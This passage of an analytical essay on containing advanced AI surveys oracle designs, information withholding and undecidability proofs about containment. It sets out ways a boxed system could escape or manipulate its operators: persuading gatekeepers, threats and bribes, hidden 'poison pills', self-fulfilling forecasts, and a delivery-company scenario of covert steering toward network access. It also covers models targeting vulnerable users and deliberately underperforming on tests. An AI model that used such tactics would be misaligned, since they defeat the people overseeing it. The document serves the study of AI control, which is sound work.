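It also points out that whoever held the keys to a working box would have enormous power. Several parties could share the keys and the computation, but this would multiply the computation required by roughly another hundred.

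### Two designs by Armstrong and O'Rourke

Encryption can close covert channels, but the operators still have to read an answer. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider what an oracle in a perfect container might do with its answers. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one possible answer would eventually get it released, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would give that answer. One of their two designs removes the reward for giving that answer, and the other takes the answer off the list of permitted ones.

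The counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. On most occasions the operators switch it off with no reward and then read what it said. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" happens. The answer goes to an automatic system instead, which waits to see what happens in the world, scores the answer and never shows it to anyone. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity the operators asked about, o is the oracle's prediction, and S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)². On average this score is highest when the prediction equals the expected value of F. The oracle does not know in advance whether an erasure will happen, and only erasures count, so its best policy is to predict F for a world in which nobody reads the prediction. An answer that tricks people into releasing it earns nothing, because people see it only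 when the reward is already fixed at zero. As *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) puts the point, the actual state of the world no longer affects the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When investors saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero when its predictions were erased but not when they were public, because it was predicting what profits would have been if nobody had seen the prediction. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its public predictions could have made a self-fulfilling prophecy by predicting 10.5 for the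 same company, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5.

A forecast of what would happen if nobody heard the forecast is less useful to an investor, but it is suitable as a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want the predictions to be self-negating, so that they can act to prevent the harm.

The counterfactual oracle works only if the automatic scoring system cannot be manipulated and can find the true answer without anyone reading the prediction. For example, if the question is whether a treatment works, someone must test the treatment after the prediction is erased. The operators also must not ask a second oracle the same question when the first oracle's answer is erased. The first oracle might account for this in its prediction, which would then describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

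Relying on erasures also slows learning, and the operators lose every erased answer. If 1% of answers are erased, the oracle needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored examples. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures occur only in the world model the system uses for planning, so the operators lose no real answers.

The low-bandwidth oracle chooses from a fixed list of answers, none of which could lead to its release. The operators see every answer, so they can base its reward on their own judgment of the results. To find out which research project is most promising, for instance, they could fund the oracle's choice and a randomly chosen project, and base the reward on how much better the oracle's choice did. They should avoid questions where giving an answer can make it true. If the oracle names the share that will rise most next week, investors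 may buy that share and drive up its price.

This design depends on the list being safe and on the oracle optimizing only for its next reward. Otherwise, the oracle could give a series of answers that are individually harmless but dangerous together. In an example from Armstrong and O'Rourke, the operators trust any message of up to five bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each oracle has only 32 safe answers to choose from, but nobody has checked the 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations. The method is safe if the operators can verify and reward the first half before they ask for the second. If they can check only the complete answer, the two oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message and share the benefits of release.

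A low-bandwidth oracle is a better choice than a counterfactual oracle when the system's motives are in doubt, which is the usual reason for containing it. A counterfactual oracle can give long answers, and the only safeguard on their honesty is that the oracle pursues nothing but the reward it was trained on. Training does not guarantee this. If the oracle has acquired another goal, it can write whatever serves that goal, and the operators will read it. A single answer from a low-bandwidth oracle is safe whatever the oracle's goals, provided every answer on its list is safe.

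### Withholding information from the system

Operators can also limit what the system knows. Babcock and colleagues list information that could help a system plan an escape, including personal details about the researchers, books on psychology, negotiation and salesmanship, and manuals for the hardware and software it runs on. A more capable system might also learn indirectly, about people from novels and about its own circuits from physics.

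Security experts usually distrust defenses that depend on secrecy, because attackers tend to find out how a system works. Babcock and colleagues argue that containment is different because researchers control everything the system learns from. They suggest a content filter to catch sensitive material accidentally included in a large dataset. A stricter approach is to train the system only in a virtual world or another closed domain, with as few clues as possible about what lies outside. Their example is DeepMind's program that learned to play Atari games. Similarly, a system trained only on formal mathematics could be very good at proofs while knowing nothing about salesmanship, but it couldn't answer questions about a disease.

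The strictest version would come with a mathematical guarantee that nobody could deduce anything important about the outside world from the virtual one. Babcock and colleagues doubt that this is achievable. Researchers disagree about how much a very intelligent system could work out from a little data. Dileep George, a cofounder of the AI company Vicarious, has argued that learning about the world takes a great deal of gradual observation. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks very little data may be enough. In his story *That Alien Message*, people receive a signal at one bit per second, and within about five hours they notice that it roughly repeats every 16,384 bits and begin to work out what it represents. The story is a useful warning against assuming that data is harmless if it arrives slowly. But Yudkowsky invented both the signal and the people who decode it, so the story is not evidence of how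 much a real system could infer.

Withholding information also conflicts with value learning, which depends on knowing what people care about. For example, a system may need to know that its operators would do almost anything to protect their children in order to act well on their behalf, but it could use the same knowledge to threaten them. Babcock and colleagues hope that some set of facts about human preferences might be enough for research on value learning but not for manipulation. But they expect value learning to make hiding information less effective, and they expect developers to need other protections against manipulation.

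### What present models already know

Current language models do not meet most of this condition even before they are contained, because developers train them on much of the public internet, along with books and computer code. This material includes operating system manuals, published descriptions of security flaws, advice on how to negotiate, and millions of personal conversations. It also includes discussions of containment. The guidelines by Babcock and colleagues, including their advice on tripwires and decoys, are freely available online.

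Developers can train a model to refuse to discuss some of these subjects, but the model may still have the knowledge. They can also filter the training data, which should work best for specialized material that appears in few places. Knowledge of people and computers is much harder to remove because it is spread through almost everything else. Even if a developer deleted every article about security flaws, the model could learn much about them from programmers' corrections to ordinary code.

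Many uses of a model also require this knowledge. A company that wants a model to find flaws in software has to let it learn about such flaws. And an agent that can run commands can usually find out within seconds what operating system it is on and which programs are installed.

Operators can still withhold local facts, such as the container's passwords, the exact settings of its tripwires and the names of the people who read the logs. A model cannot have learned these from the internet if nobody has posted them there. However, the files it receives for its work can contain such facts. A software project's change history normally lists the name and email address of every contributor, so a model given the project to repair may also receive a staff list.

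## The objection that a contained system can act through its operators

Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that even in a perfect container, "the AI can affect the world through its answers". A system with aims of its own could therefore pursue them by choosing what to answer.

### The argument and its premises

The objection has five premises:

1. Operators run a contained system because they intend to act on its output.
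2. When they act on it, the output changes the world outside the container.
3. The system can predict, at least roughly, what different outputs would lead to.
4. The system has aims concerning the outside world and chooses its output to serve them.
5. The operators cannot reliably tell such output from honest output.

People clearly act on the system's output, and this has effects. Even a developer who runs a system only to study it will use the results to decide whether to release it.

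Most replies therefore attack the other premises. Withholding information from the system makes it harder for it to predict what people will do. Reviewing answers, checking them and comparing separate systems can help operators tell honest output from manipulation. Some people argue that a system without long-term aims has no reason to manipulate anyone. Separating the people who talk to the system from those who can release it limits the effect a persuaded operator can have on the outside world.

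The argument shows that a system could act through people, but not how likely this is. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst about an oracle's abilities because nobody knows how to model them, and because a design that is safe in the hardest case should also be safe in easier ones.

### Ways of acting through people

The best-known way for a contained system to act through its operators is to persuade a gatekeeper. The system might tell the engineer who controls the network cable that a rival's AI is about to cause a disaster, and that only a connected system can stop it. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests imagining the system as a committee of very smart and convincing people who work together at high speed. Human players have sometimes talked their way out of an imaginary box.

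A system can also use offers, threats and appeals to sympathy. It might offer an operator a cure for her son's illness in return for access to a hospital's records, threaten to expose an affair it found mentioned in the project's email, or tell the night shift that each reset is like dying. Armstrong warns that altruism does not protect an operator, because the system can offer to end poverty or disease. But these approaches are fairly easy to recognize, and reporting one to a colleague will probably defeat it.

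Advice and designs are harder to judge, as was the bad repair in the earlier software test. Suppose a system writes control software for a dam. The software could work well for ten years and then open the gates under a combination of conditions that no test covered. Armstrong calls such hidden defects "poison pills".

Predictions can also be self-fulfilling, as in the earlier example of company profits. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. If the oracle announces a 10% chance, investment and effort fall until 10% is right, whereas if it announces 90%, they rise until 90% is right. Either answer would be accurate, so the oracle's choice between them determines the startup's chance of success. *Counterfactual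 Planning in AGI Systems* adds that an oracle with a lot of freedom in phrasing its answer may find a phrasing that makes the answer come true.

People can also come to depend on a system so much that it is effectively in charge. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, mentions robots that point out snipers to soldiers. If the soldiers trust a robot enough to fire wherever it points, they are more or less following its orders. In an office, following a system's recommendations is also a good way to avoid blame. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, imagines an AI corporate adviser that has never been wrong, so nobody will risk their job by going against it.

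Finally, a contained system's message may be meant for someone other than its operator. Suppose a company publishes a market report that its contained system wrote. One odd sentence means nothing to the staff, but another company's AI agent reads the report online and treats the sentence as an instruction. Publishing an answer is riskier than showing it to a few developers, because the operators cannot screen everyone who will read it.

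### Steering a company with yes and no

A system that can only answer yes or no cannot make speeches or design dams. Armstrong thinks this limit would slow social engineering considerably, but would not stop the system from steering people through the content of its answers.

Suppose a delivery company keeps a system on an isolated computer and allows it only these two answers. Over two years, the directors ask it four questions about strategy. Each time, their own experts confirm that either answer would be acceptable.

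| Question | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Should we enlarge our depot instead of opening a second one? | No | Staff must divide each day's parcels between two sites |
| Should we promise same-day delivery? | Yes | Routes change every hour instead of every night |
| Should we renew the contract with our outside route planners? | No | The company loses the only people who could plan that fast by hand |
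| Should we buy vans that receive their routes over the network? | Yes | A computer on the network can now direct the vans |

The dispatchers now ask the system hundreds of times a day which of two routes is faster, and walking over to the isolated computer has become the slowest part of the job. A director proposes connecting the system to the network and letting it send out the routes itself. The system never recommended this, and nobody asked it about the idea. The others agree to the proposal, although they would have refused on the first day.

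Four coin tosses would give the same answers one time in 16, so an auditor would find nothing odd in the record. The answers also contain no hidden message, because the directors supplied all the content in their questions and the system only chose among outcomes they had described.

To do this deliberately, the system would have to know the company well enough to foresee that same-day delivery would lead to hourly planning, and that the directors would eventually care more about speed than isolation. If the operators reset it between questions, it would also have to work out from each new question how far the plan had progressed. It could not raise a subject itself, so it would have to wait for the directors to ask a useful question.

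If the system predicted each result correctly 80% of the time, and the predictions were independent, a fixed plan of four steps would work about 41% of the time (0.8⁴), and one of 20 steps about 1% of the time. A real system could do better, because it could learn from each new question what had gone wrong and adjust.

The system would also need a goal of getting the connection, or something the connection would provide, even though that outcome was two years away. The goal would have to be strong enough for the system to give worse advice whenever the best advice would not lead to the connection. An oracle whose only goal was the reward for its next answer would have no reason to do this.

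But the four answers may also have been the best advice available. In that case, an honest system could also have brought the company to the point of connecting it to the network, so the directors could not tell from this outcome whether theirs was honest.

### Release by choice

The cases so far involve owners who want to keep the system contained, at least at first. In a 2016 post that draws on a survey written with Yampolskiy, Sotala argues that many owners will not want to contain their systems. Containment by one careful group may have limited benefit if another group later builds a system and frees it on purpose.

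Profit is the most obvious motive for putting an AI in charge of a company. The company might do better because the AI could think faster, handle more information and avoid office politics. Competitors would then feel pressure to follow. Sotala expects the risk of an expensive malfunction to hold back established companies more than startups, but even large risks do not always deter investors. A software glitch cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 2012, yet financial firms continued to trust algorithms with enormous sums.

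Armies have a similar reason, because a weapon that waits for human approval may be too slow. Sotala cites missile defense systems that give their operators only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan.

Other owners might free a system on principle. Its designers might come to see it as something like their child, with a right to act for itself, even if they knew it could not suffer. The 2018 post adds criminal and terrorist motives. Owners might also release a system because they believe, perhaps correctly, that it is too weak to do harm or that they have aligned it.

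Desperation is another motive. Sotala cites an argument by Miller that someone close to death, or on the losing side of a war, might rationally free a dangerous system. Suppose a dying man thinks the system has a 5% chance of saving him and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If he cares mainly about his own survival, he gains by releasing it, while everyone else bears most of the risk.

Sotala lists these motives without estimating how likely each one is. The commercial argument has held up well. In 2016 Sotala expected pressure to give AI systems more autonomy to begin while the systems were still narrow and to grow as they became more general. Developers now sell agents, so a lot depends on how well they judge whether an agent is fit for release.

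Owners can choose to release a system that manipulates no one and doesn't even have aims, so training staff to resist persuasion will not prevent this kind of release. Preventing it would take rules that bind the owners, and competition gives them a reason to break those rules.

### Separating staff and adding reviewers

*Why isn't AI containment the primary AI safety strategy*, a post on LessWrong, proposes countering manipulation by training staff to recognize persuasion, screening out people who are especially vulnerable to it, and using shifts so that nobody talks to the system for long. Only people who cannot release the system would talk to it, and the system would have to write in a dry style and avoid certain sensitive topics.

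Separating the people who talk to the system from those who can release it is useful and takes little effort. If the system persuades a researcher who has no access to the network cable, all she can do is write to the gatekeeper. But if the gatekeeper relies on her memo, the system's argument arrives secondhand under a trusted colleague's name. It would be better for the gatekeeper to see only test results in a fixed format, though the system might try to falsify those. Separation does not address the case of the dam software, which the engineers install without releasing the system. A dry style would not have helped the delivery company, because the answers it received were only yes or no.

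Shifts reduce each person's exposure to the system, but they also expose more people to it. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. If 2% of potential staff were vulnerable, the chance that a team of 50 included at least one vulnerable person would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The 2% comes from a simulation and is not an estimate for real employees, but at any rate above zero, a larger team is more likely to include someone vulnerable. A large team is safer only if no member can do much alone. If a serious step needed the agreement of two people chosen at random, the chance that both were vulnerable would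 be about 0.04%.

Several reviewers should also catch more than one would, provided that, like the barriers of a container, they do not all fail for the same reason. Any honest reviewer can recognize a bribe or a threat, so they probably won't all miss one. But if an answer contains a design that none of them can understand, whatever deceives one reviewer will probably deceive the others, because they read the same text with similar training. Sotala also warns that people may lack the time or confidence to verify a system's advice, especially after it has earned a good reputation. A reviewer who has approved 500 good answers may read the next one less carefully.

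### Acting only on answers that people can check

Operators could refuse to act on any answer they have not checked. As with Christiano's checkable problems, this would rule out much of the advice that people would want a very capable system for.

Armstrong suggests a version that takes less work, in which operators ask only questions they could answer themselves, given enough time, and then thoroughly check a random sample of perhaps 1,000 answers. They should choose the sample after the system has answered, because a system that can guess which answers they will check may answer those questions differently. Armstrong argues that this would give a pretty good estimate of the system's trustworthiness, however many questions the operators asked.

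Checking a random sample of answers would give a good estimate of how often the system lies, but a system may need to lie only once. Suppose it gives 100,000 answers and the operators check 1,000 at random. They are almost certain to find a false answer if 1% of the answers are false, but they have only a 1% chance if just one is. Operators should therefore check every answer that would lead to a serious or irreversible step, and use random samples for the rest.

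Even a complete check may establish only that an answer is true or reasonable. The delivery company's experts checked all four questions and correctly found that both answers to each were acceptable. They would also have had to ask where the four decisions together were leading, which is much harder to check.

### Comparing separate systems

Armstrong also suggests asking several slightly different oracles the same question and preventing them from communicating. A lie would work only if they all told the same one, which is unlikely if they differ a lot, especially if they have different motives and do not know each other's.

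Current models may be too similar for their agreement to mean much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The paper concludes that the three models are in effect "a single oracle with noise".

A standard formula shows how little the extra models add. If n forecasters have errors of equal size and the correlation between any two is r, then averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging

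n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1. Adding more models of the same kind would never bring the total above 1/0.77, or about 1.3.

This problem may get worse as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase, even after accounting for the agreement expected from their accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models, and among models that share a developer or underlying architecture. An operator should therefore choose models from different developers, though the three in the forecasting study already came from different developers.

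*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tests for shared errors without knowing the right answer. It pairs each claim with its logical opposite, so exactly one of the two is true. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error. The test misses errors that don't involve a contradiction, such as when both models accept the same false claim and consistently reject its opposite.

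These studies measured mistakes, and models that make the same mistakes would not necessarily tell the same lies. If one system lied, the others would still disagree with it if they were honest and knew the answer. But copies of one model with the same hidden aim might well choose the same lie without communicating, since each would reason the same way. Operators can treat disagreement as a warning, but agreement is only weak evidence that an answer is safe.

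### Systems with no stake in the outcome

One reply is that a system with no aims concerning the outside world has no reason to manipulate anyone. This would deal with gatekeepers, poison pills and steering all at once, but such a system is difficult to build. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) accepts that an oracle can be seen as an agent that acts through its answers, and that this would be concerning if the oracle had any real-world goals.

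If a system lacks long-term aims, that is a good reason not to fear slow, patient schemes, but the system may still manipulate people. Williams and Carroll's models learned to manipulate users because training rewarded them for positive feedback, and they needed no long-term plan to do so. A system like this might flatter or deceive an operator to get a good rating, but it would have no reason to spend two years steering a delivery company.

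*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training the system inside the box so that it is unlikely to develop preferences at all. This is a stricter condition than in earlier work on oracles, which tried to contain a superintelligence that already existed. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and its training never rewards it for what happens after people read its predictions. The data also distinguish facts from claims, recording "Author A wrote X" as a fact and leaving the predictor to estimate whether X is true. This is meant to stop it from imitating the goals and deceptions in human writing.

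Their safety argument concerns harms that would require either many coordinated false answers or very large errors. They argue that few possible predictors would make such errors in the right pattern, and that training has no reason to seek those predictors out. In simplified form, their main result is

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training has favored some predictors over others. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. For illustration, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect both quantities to be small, but they do not measure them for a real system.

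The result also does not cover the dangers of honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, interactions between predictors, or an agent that somebody builds around the predictor. The method for sorting facts from claims is so far a list of requirements rather than a finished program. Bengio and colleagues concede that a predictor might hold beliefs it cannot express in words. The proposal is a promising answer to the premise about aims, but it does not apply to current models, which developers commonly train on human approval.

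Even a predictor with no aims would need some way to choose between forecasts of 10% and 90% for the founder's startup. Bengio and colleagues leave such choices to separate software that follows explicit, audited criteria. Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to exploit any discretion in choosing, and proposes removing the choice. Heitzig thinks a counterfactual oracle would not help, because it predicts what would happen if no one read its answer, and the founder will read it.

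Heitzig's oracle reports a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Let f(C) be the chance of success if the oracle announces the set C. The oracle must report the smallest set for which

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

The founder may narrow the set to any part C′ and act on that part. The equation requires the resulting chance of success to be in the set, and every value in the set to result from acting on some C′. Heitzig proves that a smallest such set always exists, so the oracle has nothing to choose.

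In a simpler version for questions like the founder's, the oracle answers with a range. Under a mild assumption, one end is the chance of success if the oracle declines to answer, and the other is the value that repeated questioning would settle on. If the startup would have a 30% chance without a forecast, and repeated questioning would lower it to 10%, the oracle reports 10% to 30%. This omits 90%, which would also have been accurate if announced. Heitzig offers a variant that includes every self-fulfilling value, but here the range would have to run from 10% to 90%, which would tell the founder very little.

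Both versions also rely on the oracle to estimate honestly how people would react to each possible answer. A system with its own aims could misstate those estimates to get the range it wanted.

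## The argument that containment cannot be guaranteed

Careful engineering may be enough to contain an AI system about as capable as the people who built its container, but many writers think it will never be enough for a far more capable one. Vinge based this view on an intuition about what a much faster mind could do. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, by Alfonseca and colleagues, offers a mathematical proof. The proof received a lot of press attention, but it establishes less than the paper's title suggests.

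### The halting problem

Some programs finish, such as one that counts down from ten, and others run forever, such as one that keeps adding one to a number. For other programs, it is harder to tell which will happen. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program that checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops at the first exception, will finish only if the conjecture is false. As of November 2026, nobody knew whether it was.

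Solving the halting problem would require a procedure that determines, in finite time, whether any given program will finish on any given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists. If one did, a programmer could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and then does the opposite of the result. The program would loop forever if the result was "finishes" and stop if it was "runs forever", so the procedure would be wrong either way.

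Computer scientists call a yes-or-no problem undecidable if no procedure finishes with the right answer in every case. The word describes the whole set of cases, so any single case may still have a proof. A mathematician could still settle the Goldbach program, for example.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that developers have a precise definition of harm and a perfect container in which to examine the system. They prove in five steps that, even then, no general test can determine for certain whether a program R, given an input D that describes the state of the world, would harm people.

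1. Suppose there is a perfect test, Harm(R, D), which always finishes and correctly answers yes or no for any program and input.
2. Take any computation, such as the Goldbach search. Call the program T and its input I.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which runs T on I and then, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
4. Running T harms nobody, because T only calculates. HaltHarm therefore does harm if T finishes, and only then.
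5. Apply the test to HaltHarm without running it. If the answer is yes, T finishes. If the answer is no, T runs forever.

The test would therefore solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, no procedure can correctly sort every possible program into harmful and harmless.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs in general to a superintelligent one by assuming that such a system could simulate any other program on any input. They conclude that containment is "incomputable" and that, even at best, developers must accept a small rate of error.

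*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows that violations of a rule can be easier to detect than compliance. If programs must never open a certain safe, running them will eventually expose every violator, but no procedure can eventually clear every program that obeys. If a published report must not depend on a secret, no procedure can eventually identify every violator or clear every program that obeys. One reason is that a finished report looks the same as one whose next line is slow to arrive.

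### Isolation without prediction

An air gap blocks harmful and harmless messages alike, so nobody has to tell them apart. The theorem does not rule out such barriers, and Alfonseca and colleagues start by assuming a perfect one. They call a machine containable only if some strategy stops it when it would do harm and lets it act otherwise. By that definition, a machine locked in a vault forever is not contained, because the vault also stops it from doing anything useful. Their theorem shows that developers cannot have a general method for certifying systems for release, but it does not address whether a barrier will hold.

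But the difficulty returns when somebody uses the output. If a contained system writes a program, the people who install it want to know whether it is harmful, and no test can determine this for every program. They can run the program under a monitor that blocks particular acts, such as opening a network connection, without having to predict what the program will do. But the monitor cannot block harm in general, because nobody has a precise definition of harm. It also does not stop the AI system from acting through its operators.

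### Rejecting whatever a checker cannot clear

In the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, Iyad Rahwan, who co-wrote the paper, says that if a containment algorithm ran on without an answer, people would not know whether it was still analyzing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI. He considers such an algorithm unusable. A time limit would solve this problem, since a program that the algorithm had not cleared within, say, an hour would not run.

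The Linux operating system accepts certain extension programs only if a verifier can prove them safe, so it rejects some safe ones. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that never approves an unsafe program must fail to approve infinitely many safe ones. At least one of these is about as long as the checker. It takes an unsafe action if the checker approves it and otherwise does nothing. Because the checker never approves an unsafe program, it cannot approve this one, so the program does nothing and is safe.

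A strict checker answers the theorem, but it also rejects useful programs. Pérez-Acle tested a very simple rule on small model machines, accepting only those with no instruction to open the safe. The rule accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. A large neural network is vastly more complicated, and a checker that required proof might well reject every network a developer wanted to use.

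### Proving that a particular program is safe

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, objected that engineers are interested in particular programs, not arbitrary ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes, for example, is easy to predict. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers have also proved that an operating system meets its specification.

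Alfonseca and colleagues had considered such methods and argued that these work only for highly restricted programs, and that a machine able to help with epidemics or climate change could not be so restricted. CSER replies that epidemics and climate change are not arbitrary problems either, and that developers could build even a very capable system that does not run arbitrary programs. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, suggest that developers build such a system from a finite set of operations they have already proved aligned, and design it to always stop after a finite number of steps.

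CSER is right about the logic, but its suggestion does not fit how developers now build AI. They train a network and then try to find out what it does, and coding agents routinely write and run their own programs. CSER concedes that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice.

The paper's example of the busy beaver gives some idea of the gap. A busy beaver is a very simple machine that, for its number of internal states, writes as many symbols as possible before it stops. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote in 2021, mathematicians knew this maximum only for machines with fewer than five states. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024, decades after the problem was posed. Particular cases can be solved, but this one took an enormous effort.

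Proof may be more useful for the container than for the AI system inside it. The software that enforces a sandbox is a specific program that engineers can keep small, and "sends nothing to the network" is much easier to define than "harms nobody". Such a proof would still depend on the hardware working as the engineers assumed and on nobody physically connecting the machine to a network.

### Finite machines and changing ones

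Turing's proof concerns machines with unlimited time and memory, which no real computer has. A machine with finite memory must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself. In principle, a checker could run the machine until it stopped or repeated a state.

The wait could be very long. A machine with 300 bits of memory, enough for about 38 letters of text, has roughly 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Pérez-Acle shows that clever analysis cannot always shorten the wait. If a program must not open the safe within a certain time, then for some programs any checker that is always right needs about that much time to decide. These programs again run the checker and do the opposite of its verdict, so an early verdict is wrong. Pérez-Acle wrote eight checkers and a matching program for each. The checker that ran its program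 for the whole period was right every time, and the other seven were wrong at every time limit tested.

Such programs seldom arise by chance. Among 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that about 1.6% were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps exposed all the unsafe ones. A system trying to get past a checker would not write programs at random, but it would need the checker's code to use this particular trick. That is a good reason to keep the code out of the container.

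In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that even if developers prove a system is safe today, no algorithm can determine in every case whether it will remain safe after it modifies itself. Gumbau Mezquita therefore objects to Melo and colleagues that a proof about one finite machine does not cover whatever that machine turns itself into. Having a second AI supervise the first does not help, because a supervisor able to audit a general system would also be general, and someone would have to verify it too.

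Developers could refuse any modification that did not come with its own proof. This is the reject-by-default reply again, and it has the same drawback. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that containment methods can work if they sacrifice the system's freedom to change, the speed of checking or the exactness of the guarantee. Losing the freedom to change seems a small sacrifice for a system under test, but it would matter more in a race to build the next version.

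### Recognizing superintelligence

The paper's second result is that people may not know when superintelligence has arrived. Alfonseca and colleagues treat being superintelligent as a property of what a program computes, and they apply Rice's theorem, proved in 1953. Under that theorem, if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

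Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, considers this a mistake. Rice's theorem covers only properties that depend on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, not on how it computes them. Fox argues that intelligence depends partly on speed. If ChatGPT took a year to answer each question, people would probably think it less intelligent, even if the answers were identical. If speed counts, Rice's theorem does not apply and the result is unproved. It could still be true, because some properties outside the theorem are also undecidable.

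Fox makes a similar objection about containment. A program might write a secret in its memory, where somebody could read it, and erase it before giving a harmless answer. Whether a program leaks therefore depends partly on how it works. This objection does not affect the HaltHarm proof, which does not use Rice's theorem, as long as harm means what Alfonseca and colleagues take it to mean. Fox still expects containment to be undecidable, partly because human players have persuaded gatekeepers to let them out of an imaginary box. Those games give reason to worry about gatekeepers, but they are not evidence that containment is undecidable.

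Even if the second result were proved, it would matter little in practice, because developers need to assess only the few models they have trained, not every possible program. They can do that by giving the models hard tasks. The more serious problem is that a capable system might deliberately do badly on these tasks.

### Why containment might fail in the long run

Vinge asks readers to imagine being locked in a house, with limited access to data, by masters who think a million times more slowly. He argues that a prisoner who had years to think could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. If a master took an hour to consider a message, the prisoner would have what felt like 114 years to prepare the next one.

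However, the operators control the computer and can slow or pause it while they read. The prisoner also learns about the masters only as fast as they reply, and so may have to base a century of thought on one short message. Vinge recognized that speed alone has limits, and doubted that a dog's mind run very fast for a thousand years would produce any human insight. He thought the more important case was a mind that differs from a human one in quality as well as speed. We can learn little about that case from the prisoner in the house, except that people would find it hard to foresee what such a mind might try.

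The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a more general claim in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* (Hibbard, 2005) quotes him as writing that "greater intelligence will always find a way to circumvent measures" devised by a lesser one. "Always" is too strong, because no amount of intelligence can recover a message without its key if the key is random, as long as the message, and used only once. Fox argues that no machine, however intelligent, can break the laws of physics or compute what Turing showed to be uncomputable. But most real barriers depend on ordinary software and people as well as on mathematics and physics, so Kurzweil's claim is more plausible as a prediction about actual containers than as a law. Hibbard objects instead that designers could build the greater intelligence so that it does not want to circumvent the measures.

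The attacker also seems to have an advantage, because it needs only one gap and the defender has to close them all. If a container has 200 possible weaknesses and its builders have a 99% chance of dealing with each, the chance that they deal with all of them is about 13%. Monitoring gives the defender a similar advantage, because a system that wants to stay undetected has to avoid every alarm. If each attempt to find a gap has a 10% chance of setting one off, a system that needs 20 attempts has about a 12% chance of making them all unnoticed. With defence in depth, it would have to find several gaps and would probably need more attempts. A system that could find the gaps by thought alone would avoid this risk.

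The builders could close more gaps by isolating the system further, but this would make it less useful. Its owners lose roughly the value of what it could do with more access, and this loss grows as the system becomes more capable. They will therefore be most tempted to loosen the restrictions when the system is most capable, which is also when containment is most needed.

None of this makes eventual failure certain. A steady 1% chance of escape each year would mean about a 63% chance of at least one escape over a century. If better containers halved the yearly chance every year, the total chance would never exceed 2%. The pessimists expect the yearly chance to rise because they think systems will improve faster than containers. This is a plausible forecast about two rates of progress, but nobody can prove it from computability theory.

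### A supplement, or a reason not to build

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* makes much the same distinction as that between containment and alignment, but uses the terms capability control and motivation selection. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists boxing, tripwires, rewards for cooperation and deliberate limits on a system's abilities under capability control. Bostrom regards capability control as a temporary supplement to work on a system's aims, because people will eventually have to get a superintelligent system's aims right unless they mean to keep it locked up forever. Yampolskiy was willing to do that, and wrote that an AI should never leave its box "regardless of circumstances", in a passage quoted by Alfonseca and colleagues.

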